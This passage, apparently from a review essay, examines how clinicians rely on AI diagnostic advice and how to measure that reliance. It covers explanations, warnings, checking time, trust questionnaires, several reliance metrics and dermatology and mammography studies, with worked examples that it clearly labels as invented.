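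Cited sources seem easier to check than similar images, because a clinician can read a passage and judge whether it supports the answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered each question, saw the AI's answer, and then had to say whether each cited passage supported it before they could change their own. Their ratings helped distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others.

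The ratings did not protect physicians from errors that looked well supported, though.

| Physician switched to the AI's answer | Found a supporting passage | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who found support for the advice accepted far more of it, both correct and incorrect. Their d′ was about 0.3, compared with 1.0 when they found none. They seem to have applied a much lower threshold for accepting advice, with no sign of better discrimination. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage described the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

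However, the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians already inclined to switch may have been quicker to see support, and a wrong answer seemed supported in only 23 decisions. Still, in 15 of the 17 harmful switches, the physician had judged that at least one passage supported the AI's wrong answer.

### Making people stop and think

A designer can make checking harder to avoid instead of making it easier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos popularised this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using what they call cognitive forcing functions. These interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people wait for the AI's advice or commit to an answer before seeing it. Their participants were laypeople judging the nutritional content of meals.

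The forced-thinking designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also accepted less of the AI's correct advice. Forcing people to think may therefore have mainly raised their threshold for accepting advice, whereas the persuasive text in the hospital example lowered it. If the AI is more accurate than its users, a higher threshold can prevent more correct decisions than wrong ones.

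People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose between displays by asking clinicians which one they trusted most might have rejected the safest one. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

The results have not carried over reliably to clinical judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forced-thinking designs did not reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations. The designs were least effective for participants low in need for cognition.

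In a small Japanese trial, asking physicians to judge the AI's advice did not help them either. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

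The physicians who answered this extra question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46.0% for the others. The difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Their answers to the question are more informative, since they said the right diagnosis was on the list for 87 of the 100 lists that contained it, but also for 64 of the 100 that didn't. They had to judge the list to answer the question, but they had no new way of judging it.

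Physicians who had to judge each list also rated the AI's accuracy higher afterwards (72.5% compared with 45% in the other group), but this difference could also be due to chance. Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians who judged a list correctly were more often right about the diagnosis (54.5% compared with 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging the list improves diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list.

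### Warnings about particular cases

In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians with AI training evaluate six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. A randomly assigned half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three other AI models.

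Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the better results suggesting that design can improve reliance, because half of the advice was wrong and the warning took only a moment to read. But the score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from catching errors. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, although only the light could help physicians tell one case from another.

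The light is a second piece of advice, from other AI models, about how far to rely on the first, so it does not really make the first checkable. If those models share ChatGPT's mistakes, physicians will see a green light beside an error and have even less reason to question it. Other models may also detect deliberately planted errors more easily than mistakes AI models make on their own.

A hospital could go further and withhold advice that is probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw inaccurate AI predictions with clinicians for whom the system withheld them. Seeing the wrong predictions significantly lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions, and withholding them restored much of the lost accuracy. However, withholding predictions also made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment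 untreated, though only if the clinicians had no AI experience. These clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Whether checking takes too long

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but a clinician who checks every recommendation may save none. Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to read an X-ray unaided and the AI is right 80% of the time. A doctor who checks every AI reading and redoes the wrong ones unaided spends the checking time plus an average of 0.6 minutes per X-ray. Even if the doctor catches every error, this saves time only if each check takes less than 2.4 minutes. In general, checking must take less than p times as long as doing the task unaided, where p is the AI's accuracy.

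Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory suggests that busy clinicians will stop checking well before this limit, because accepting the advice unchecked takes almost no time. The maze experiments paid people to concentrate on a single task, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has other patients waiting. A display that works in a quiet experiment may therefore fail on a ward, even if it shows everything a clinician needs to find the error.

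The measured effects on clinicians' time are mostly small. In Kayser and colleagues' study, written explanations added about seven seconds per film. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the time per scan was 17.2 seconds before explanations and 19.6 with them, which was not a significant difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But none of these studies established that clinicians spent the time checking the advice, and the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained little accuracy.

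Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, observed more of how clinicians check AI advice. Their system predicts a patient's risk and lets clinicians trace the prediction back through the patient's visits and test results. In a study of 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians, it lowered mental workload and raised confidence, but accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer, often looking for evidence against the AI's conclusion. Junior clinicians explored less and used the system to organise their analysis. If inexperienced clinicians are also more likely to accept errors, they may be checking the AI less than senior clinicians despite needing to check it more.

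Spending a few minutes checking the AI's advice may be worthwhile for a possible cancer, even if the AI then saves no time. For routine films, checking only the doubtful ones makes more sense. An extra minute on each of 1,000 X-rays adds up to almost 17 hours, compared with just over three if a doctor checks only 200 flagged by a warning system. This approach depends on the flags finding most of the errors, because a doctor who expects a warning will probably look less carefully at the other 800.

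## The view that trust is the wrong thing to measure

The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment followed more of the AI's wrong advice when it came with explanations, but their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed. Some researchers conclude from results like this that a trust score can't show whether clinicians rely on an AI appropriately. If a doctor accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient with heart failure, the patient comes to harm whatever the doctor's trust score, and researchers can record acceptance directly.

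Raees and Papangelis argue that people may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them, so neither trust nor confidence ratings measure whether they accept the right advice. Clinical researchers still mostly use questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 used behaviour such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and only six used a measure that accounted for whether the AI was right. Twenty-eight reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system. Strong and colleagues caution that such a rise is not evidence of appropriate reliance.

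### Lower trust in wrong advice, and half of it accepted

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, published by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses in October 2026, describes an experiment that recorded both trust and acceptance for every AI recommendation. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, along with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each one. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong.

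Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.0). But they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or 16.5%. The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four correct ones. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, yet 16 of the 34 participants accepted the fifth recommendation.

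These averages don't establish that clinicians sensed the errors and followed the advice anyway. Half of the participants might have recognised a given error, rated their trust in the advice low and rejected it, while the other half noticed nothing, rated their trust high and accepted it. Average trust would still fall and acceptance would be 50%, even though everyone had acted on their own level of trust. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether trust led individual participants to accept or reject advice.

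Acceptance also fell when the advice was wrong, from 83.5% to 50% (a d′ of about 1.0), so trust and behaviour moved in the same direction. But the trust scores alone were not enough to work out how often people accepted wrong advice. A hospital that knew only that its staff trusted wrong advice less might have assumed that they were rejecting most of it.

The 50% figure may not apply to ordinary clinical work. The AI was right less than half the time, and participants could see this from the feedback. Clinicians would have less reason to doubt an AI that is usually right, and might accept a larger share of its errors. Most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care, and nobody independently checked their credentials. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them.

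The researchers also counted missing responses as rejections. One set of cases had a 45-second limit, which expired 50 times before a participant recorded a decision. Leaving these out raises acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 51.7%, and lowers rejection of correct advice to 13.2%. This choice therefore affects the estimate of under-reliance more than the estimate of over-reliance.

The trust score also has two problems that would tend to make trust and acceptance look more closely related than they are. First, one of its three questions asked how likely participants were to act on the advice, which is closer to a prediction of behaviour than to an attitude. Second, the question about accepting or rejecting the advice came first on the same screen, so participants may have adjusted their trust ratings to fit the choice they had just made.

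The experiment didn't test any way of raising trust, which is its most important limitation for hospitals that want to do so. It gives a reason to measure acceptance as well as trust, but can't show whether raising trust would have led participants to accept more errors.

### Attitudes can still predict how much advice people accept

Clinicians' attitudes to AI seem to predict whether they accept its advice, which suggests that trust has some bearing on behaviour. Jackson and colleagues found 11 studies that assessed clinicians' attitudes before they used an AI. In ten of them, attitudes predicted how readily clinicians accepted its recommendations. The reviewers count this among their most robust findings.

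Although ten of the 11 studies found an effect, at most three support the claim that trust in AI, measured as an attitude, predicts acceptance. Four studies measured trust in AI, including the one that found no effect. Five measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability, including one that also measured trust. The other three inferred attitudes by comparing how often clinicians accepted advice from an AI and from a human.

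None of the 11 studies tested whether baseline attitudes affected clinicians' performance. Of the 45 studies in the review, 18 recorded what clinicians did with the advice, but only two measured how often they agreed with wrong advice. A researcher could therefore learn from this literature that trusting clinicians accept more advice, but not whether the extra advice was good.

Both sets of findings can hold if trust predicts how much advice a person accepts but not which advice. Suppose two doctors both rate their trust in an AI at 6 out of 7 and accept 90% of its correct readings. One checks the film whenever something looks odd and accepts 30% of the wrong readings. The other rarely checks and accepts 70%, more than twice as many errors at the same level of trust. In signal detection terms, trust may reflect the doctors' threshold for accepting advice but not their discrimination, which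 is their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Trust may also affect what people check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, people who trusted the system more followed more of its advice and made more use of its explanations. People who consulted the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. These are only correlations, but we would expect them if trusting people read the AI's argument and wary people checked the evidence themselves.

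A single trust score per person can't show which recommendations that person would accept, because it is the same for every case. Ratings of individual recommendations seem to carry more information. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British laypeople an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI's performance differed between sets. Which set participants saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their case-by-case trust ratings, but only 0.2% of the variation in their scores on a 30-question trust scale completed at the end.

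However, the case-by-case ratings may have measured only perceived accuracy. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it seemed. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. People rating their trust in a single prediction may simply be guessing whether it is right, but that guess is still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether people can tell good advice from bad.

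The objection to trust scores is strongest against a single score for the whole system. But a study that recorded only behaviour couldn't establish whether an intervention had raised trust. If clinicians accepted more errors after a hospital added explanations, the cause might be higher trust, or the explanations might have taken time away from reading the film. Strong and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both recommend measuring attitudes and behaviour together.

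### Acceptance can stay the same while checking changes

Recording acceptance alone can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a German hospital reviewed a system's suggestions for improving a shift schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift had too many staff. Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and reviewed six suggestions with a brief explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

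The explanations raised the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the advice from 18.8% to 23.7% and lowered the share they spent on the schedule from 71.2% to 63.5%. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their trust and confidence did not change significantly.

Participants could see from the schedule whether a suggested change would leave a shift short of staff. If they looked at it less because the explanation had satisfied them, they might have been more likely to accept a poor suggestion. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. They did not compare acceptance of good and bad suggestions, so nobody knows whether the change in attention did any harm. With 16 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate change in acceptance.

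### Four outcomes when the clinician and the AI disagree

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how people act on AI advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used when answers are numbers, is the fraction of the distance they move from their first answer towards the AI's. If a doctor plans a dose of 10 mg, the AI suggests 20 mg and the doctor settles on 15 mg, the weight of advice is 0.5. Neither measure takes account of whether the AI was right.

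In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a scheme that does. The clinician makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. When exactly one of the first judgement and the advice is right, there are four possible outcomes, which von Felten and colleagues set out:

- Correct AI reliance: the clinician was wrong at first and switches to the AI's correct answer.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the clinician was wrong at first and keeps that answer, although the AI was right.
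- Correct self-reliance: the clinician was right at first and keeps that answer, although the AI was wrong.
- Incorrect AI reliance: the clinician was right at first and switches to the AI's wrong answer. (Von Felten and colleagues call this "over-reliance", a narrower use of the term than the usual one.)

Two rates summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of the AI's useful corrections that the clinician accepts. Relative self-reliance is the share of the clinician's own right answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice.

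relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays, each showing either pneumonia or heart failure. These figures are invented. The doctor's first reading is right on 70 X-rays, and the AI's is right on 80. They agree on 70 X-rays, and are both right on 60 of those and both wrong on ten. On the other 30, the AI is right 20 times and the doctor ten times.

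| Films on which they disagree | Doctor switches to the AI's reading | Doctor keeps the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (20 films) | 12 | 8 |
| AI wrong (10 films) | 4 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 10, also 60%. The doctor's final accuracy is 78%. If the hospital adds a persuasive text and the doctor switches to the AI's answer on 16 of the 20 films and 7 of the 10, relative AI reliance rises to 80% and relative self-reliance falls to 30%. Accuracy rises by only one point, to 79%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would see almost no change.

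For the physicians who answered Chanda and colleagues' dermatology questions, the same calculation gives a relative AI reliance of 64% (110 of 171) and a relative self-reliance of 65% (31 of 48). The physicians accepted the AI's corrections and resisted its errors at about the same rate. This is hard to see from the raw counts because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

An intervention can make people accept good advice more often but reject bad advice less often, so researchers need to measure both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they used only features of the case. But explanations with examples lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. If researchers had measured only how often people took good advice, the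 examples would have looked like an improvement.

Schemmer and colleagues' scheme requires clinicians to make a first judgement before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they respond to it. A doctor who has already diagnosed heart failure may defend that diagnosis more than one who sees the AI's reading along with the film. Buçinca and colleagues used this kind of commitment to reduce over-reliance. A trial that collects first judgements may therefore underestimate how many errors clinicians accept when they see the AI's reading from the start.

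### Three ways to count the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers do not agree on which decisions to count. The 22 experiments in their review reflect three views of appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional view, under which appropriate reliance depends only on whether the final decision followed correct or incorrect advice. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. Two used the dominance view, which comes from work by Federico Cabitza and colleagues and depends on whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

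The table applies all three to the invented doctor before the hospital adds the persuasive text.

| First reading | AI | Final reading | Films | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
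| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

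The labels can be confusing because "over-reliance" in the dominance view means switching to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right. When a doctor drops a wrong diagnosis for the AI's right one, this is "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view but appropriate reliance in the traditional view.

The numbers can differ as much as the labels. Each row below is a reasonable way to measure how much the same doctor over-relies on the AI. The last row uses the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, although it doesn't match how their table applies the traditional view.

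| Rate of over-reliance | Before the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all the AI's errors that become the final reading | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Share of the doctor's right first readings that wrong advice overturns | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Harmful switches as a share of all disagreements | 4 of 30 (13%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

All three rates rise, but a reader who saw only the last might think the problem was minor. A reader comparing two published studies could also mistake a difference in definition for a difference between two AI systems.

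The traditional view's main weakness is that it can't separate good judgement from coincidence. It credits the doctor with appropriate reliance on the 60 films where both readings were right from the start, even though the advice changed nothing. Like accuracy, a combined score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people accept more advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against taking these gains as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

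The appropriateness view avoids this by including only disagreements, while the dominance view includes every case but separates help from harm. Neither has been tested much with clinicians. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review recruited laypeople or online workers, for tasks that ranged from nutrition to classifying birds, and only one involved medical diagnosis.

### Comparing a clinician with a rational decision-maker

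All three views judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard counts even a sensible decision to follow the AI as over-reliance if the advice turns out to be wrong.

They also point out a contradiction, which the invented doctor illustrates. Before the hospital adds the text, the doctor has 14 cases of over-reliance and eight of under-reliance under the traditional view, and so seems to follow the AI too much. Yet the doctor's accuracy with the AI is 78%, and copying the AI every time would give 80%, so by that comparison the doctor follows it too little.

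Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare it with the reliance level of a hypothetical rational decision-maker, who sees the same film and the same two readings, knows how likely each reading is to be right on that kind of film, and always picks the more likely one.

Suppose 20 of the invented doctor's 30 disagreements with the AI involve sharp films and 10 involve blurred films taken at the bedside. The AI is right on 18 of the sharp films but only two of the blurred ones. A rational doctor follows the AI on every sharp film and ignores it on every blurred one, which gives a reliance level of 67% and a final accuracy of 86%, the benchmark. The baseline is the accuracy from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher, which is 80% here. The six-point difference is the most that combining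 the two readings can add.

The framework then splits the doctor's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Before the text, the doctor follows the AI in 16 of the 30 disagreements. A rational doctor who could follow it only 16 times would choose 16 sharp films and be right on 82.8% of all films on average. Relying too little therefore accounts for 3.2 points of the shortfall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 4.8 points are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong films.

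| | Before the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (best level: 67%) | 53% | 77% |
| Result by this definition | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Reliance loss | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Discrimination loss | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 79% |

Guo and colleagues report each loss as a fraction of the gap between baseline and benchmark, but the losses here are in points of accuracy, which are easier to follow. The text brings the doctor's reliance on the AI closer to the right amount but makes the doctor slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. From these figures, a hospital would know that more persuasion was unlikely to help and that the doctor needed to recognise blurred films as the AI's weak spot. When Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, they found sources of loss that the original interpretations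 had not accounted for.

The framework also implies a limit on what explanations can do. Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation adds no information to the case and the AI's recommendation, so a rational decision-maker learns nothing new from it. On that assumption, an explanation can help a real doctor get closer to 86% but can't raise that figure. A guideline the doctor had never read might raise it, since the guideline would add information.

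The main difficulty is calculating the benchmark. In the example, only the blurring of the film matters. With real patients, researchers would have to estimate how likely the AI is to be right given everything the doctor could see, and they might leave out a clue that an experienced radiologist would use. The reliance level can also mislead on its own, because only the discrimination loss shows whether the doctor follows the AI in the right cases. A doctor who follows the AI in exactly 67% of disagreements has an appropriate level by this definition, even if many of the cases where the doctor follows it are blurred films, on which the AI is usually wrong.

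### Errors that the clinician and the AI share

The invented doctor and the AI made the same mistake on ten films, half of the AI's 20 errors. None of the measures handles these films satisfactorily. The traditional view counts all ten as over-reliance, although the doctor would have given the same wrong reading without the AI. Relative self-reliance leaves them out because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the advice relied on it. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker also gets them wrong, because it can choose only between the doctor's reading and the AI's, and both are wrong.

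Leaving out cases where the AI agrees with the doctor assumes that its agreement is harmless, which it may not be. If a doctor wrongly leans towards pneumonia and the AI agrees, the doctor may feel reassured and skip the blood test for heart failure. A record of switches would show no effect because the diagnosis stayed the same, even though the advice led the doctor to skip a test that could have revealed the error. Under the dominance view, this pattern at least counts as harmful, although that view can't show whether the AI caused the harm either.

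Shared errors are likely to be common wherever the same films are hard for both clinicians and AI. They could also increase if clinicians learn from the AI over months of use, because a doctor who has come to read films as the AI does will disagree with it less often. Relative self-reliance would then be calculated from fewer cases, and could stay high while the number of wrong diagnoses grew.

All of these measures also require a known right answer and a clear decision to accept or reject, and many clinical decisions have neither. Clinicians may accept only part of the advice, as in the breast-imaging simulation, and Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no single correct version to compare it with. For example, a doctor might change three items in a two-page treatment plan written by an AI, leave one dangerous dose unchanged, and sign it. Researchers would have to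 score each recommendation separately to judge how well the doctor relied on the AI.

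## Who accepts wrong advice, and under what conditions

An experiment can show that clinicians accept an AI's errors without showing that more trust makes them accept more. In an invented example, doctors working alone are right on 70% of the X-rays that an AI misreads. They are right on 50% when they see the AI's wrong reading, and on 42% when an explanation comes with it. The wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 points and the explanation lowers it by another 8, but only those 8 points count against using explanations to raise trust. To measure this added harm, researchers have to show people wrong advice both with and without the intervention. Most research on who accepts errors instead compares wrong advice with right advice, or with no advice.

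### Laypeople and physicians diagnosing skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both kinds of harm in 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, after it had appeared as a preprint.

Each layperson classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's diagnosis and confidence either alone or with a heat map, three similar images that shared the diagnosis, or a written explanation.

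A second model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis without asking whether it was correct. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the explanation.

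| Change in laypeople's accuracy with AI (preprint figures, percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice did harm with every display. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written explanation increased that harm by 6.5 points and the benefit of right advice by 4.8 points. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.03). This is good evidence that fluent text makes an AI more persuasive to laypeople, whether it is right or wrong.

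Laypeople still did best overall with the text, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, they would have done worse with the text than with the diagnosis alone if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly attributed the overall gain to the quality of the AI model in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

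Xu and colleagues describe the laypeople's trust in the text as misplaced, but they infer that trust from changes in accuracy. Participants rated how much they trusted the AI, but in the main analysis Xu and colleagues use these ratings only as a background variable and do not compare them between displays. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can cause additional harm, but not that it did so by raising trust.

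### Why the physicians seemed to resist

The physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which reports the published version, the AI's diagnosis alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points. Adding a written explanation reduced the gain to 17.7 points, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. In the preprint, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any display when the AI was wrong. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

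That may be true, but without the AI, the first diagnosis these physicians listed was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few right answers that bad advice could change. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has accepted an error, but their accuracy stays the same.

The accuracy that people lose to wrong advice is roughly the product of two shares:

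loss = share right at first × share of those right answers given up

The second share is one minus relative self-reliance, a measure from Schemmer and colleagues. The laypeople were right about 70% of the time on their own, and their accuracy fell 21 percentage points when wrong advice came with a written explanation, so they abandoned roughly 30% of their right answers. At the same rate, the physicians would have lost only about 3.5 points.

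A loss that small would have been hard to detect with any one display. Together, the 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong diagnoses. If they were right at first on 11.5% of those cases, they had about 44 right answers to lose, or 11 for each display. When the AI was wrong, the confidence interval for the written explanation compared with the diagnosis alone ran from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

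The physicians also resisted a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, less than half the AI's rate. Even if the AI was right in all of those cases, the physicians put another diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where its advice was correct. Many seem to have listed the AI's answer lower down, because the share of cases with the right diagnosis somewhere among their three rose from 16% to about 60%. A physician who rarely puts the AI's answer first will avoid many of its errors even without being able to recognise them. In signal detection terms, the physicians may have had a high threshold for accepting advice rather than a good ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

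The written explanations may have had a different benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). A doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis may refer the patient to a dermatologist. For laypeople, the written explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. They called participants "deferential" if those participants answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. Columbia University presents the comparison as evidence that resistance to wrong advice grows with clinical experience.

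However, the label measures skill as well as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those cases wrong. For a student who was right 5% of the time, the chance would be almost nine in ten. The researchers adjusted for participants' self-reported knowledge of skin disease, but this may not capture all of the difference in skill. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants did worse before getting any help, since less skilled people are more likely to get the label.

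### Experts with more to lose

Radiologists usually read mammograms correctly on their own, so wrong advice can lead them to abandon a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

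| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better. If we assume they would have scored as well alone as they did with correct suggestions (the middle column), inexperienced radiologists lost 75% of their right answers when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced radiologists lost 45%. This probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

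A smaller study did compare experts with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases both ways. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These were errors of omission, in which the AI's wrong advice was its failure to flag a cancer. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study can't show how often such errors would happen in real screening.

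The radiologists' and physicians' results are easier to reconcile once we know how often each group was right before seeing the advice. A specialist who is right 80% of the time and abandons a quarter of those correct answers loses 20 points of accuracy. A generalist who is right 10% of the time and abandons half of them loses only 5 points, despite being twice as likely to abandon a correct answer. A study that measures only the fall in accuracy can therefore make the more easily persuaded group look more resistant.

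The most competent quarter of Khanna and colleagues' students, for whom explanations were a net loss, also had more right answers to lose.

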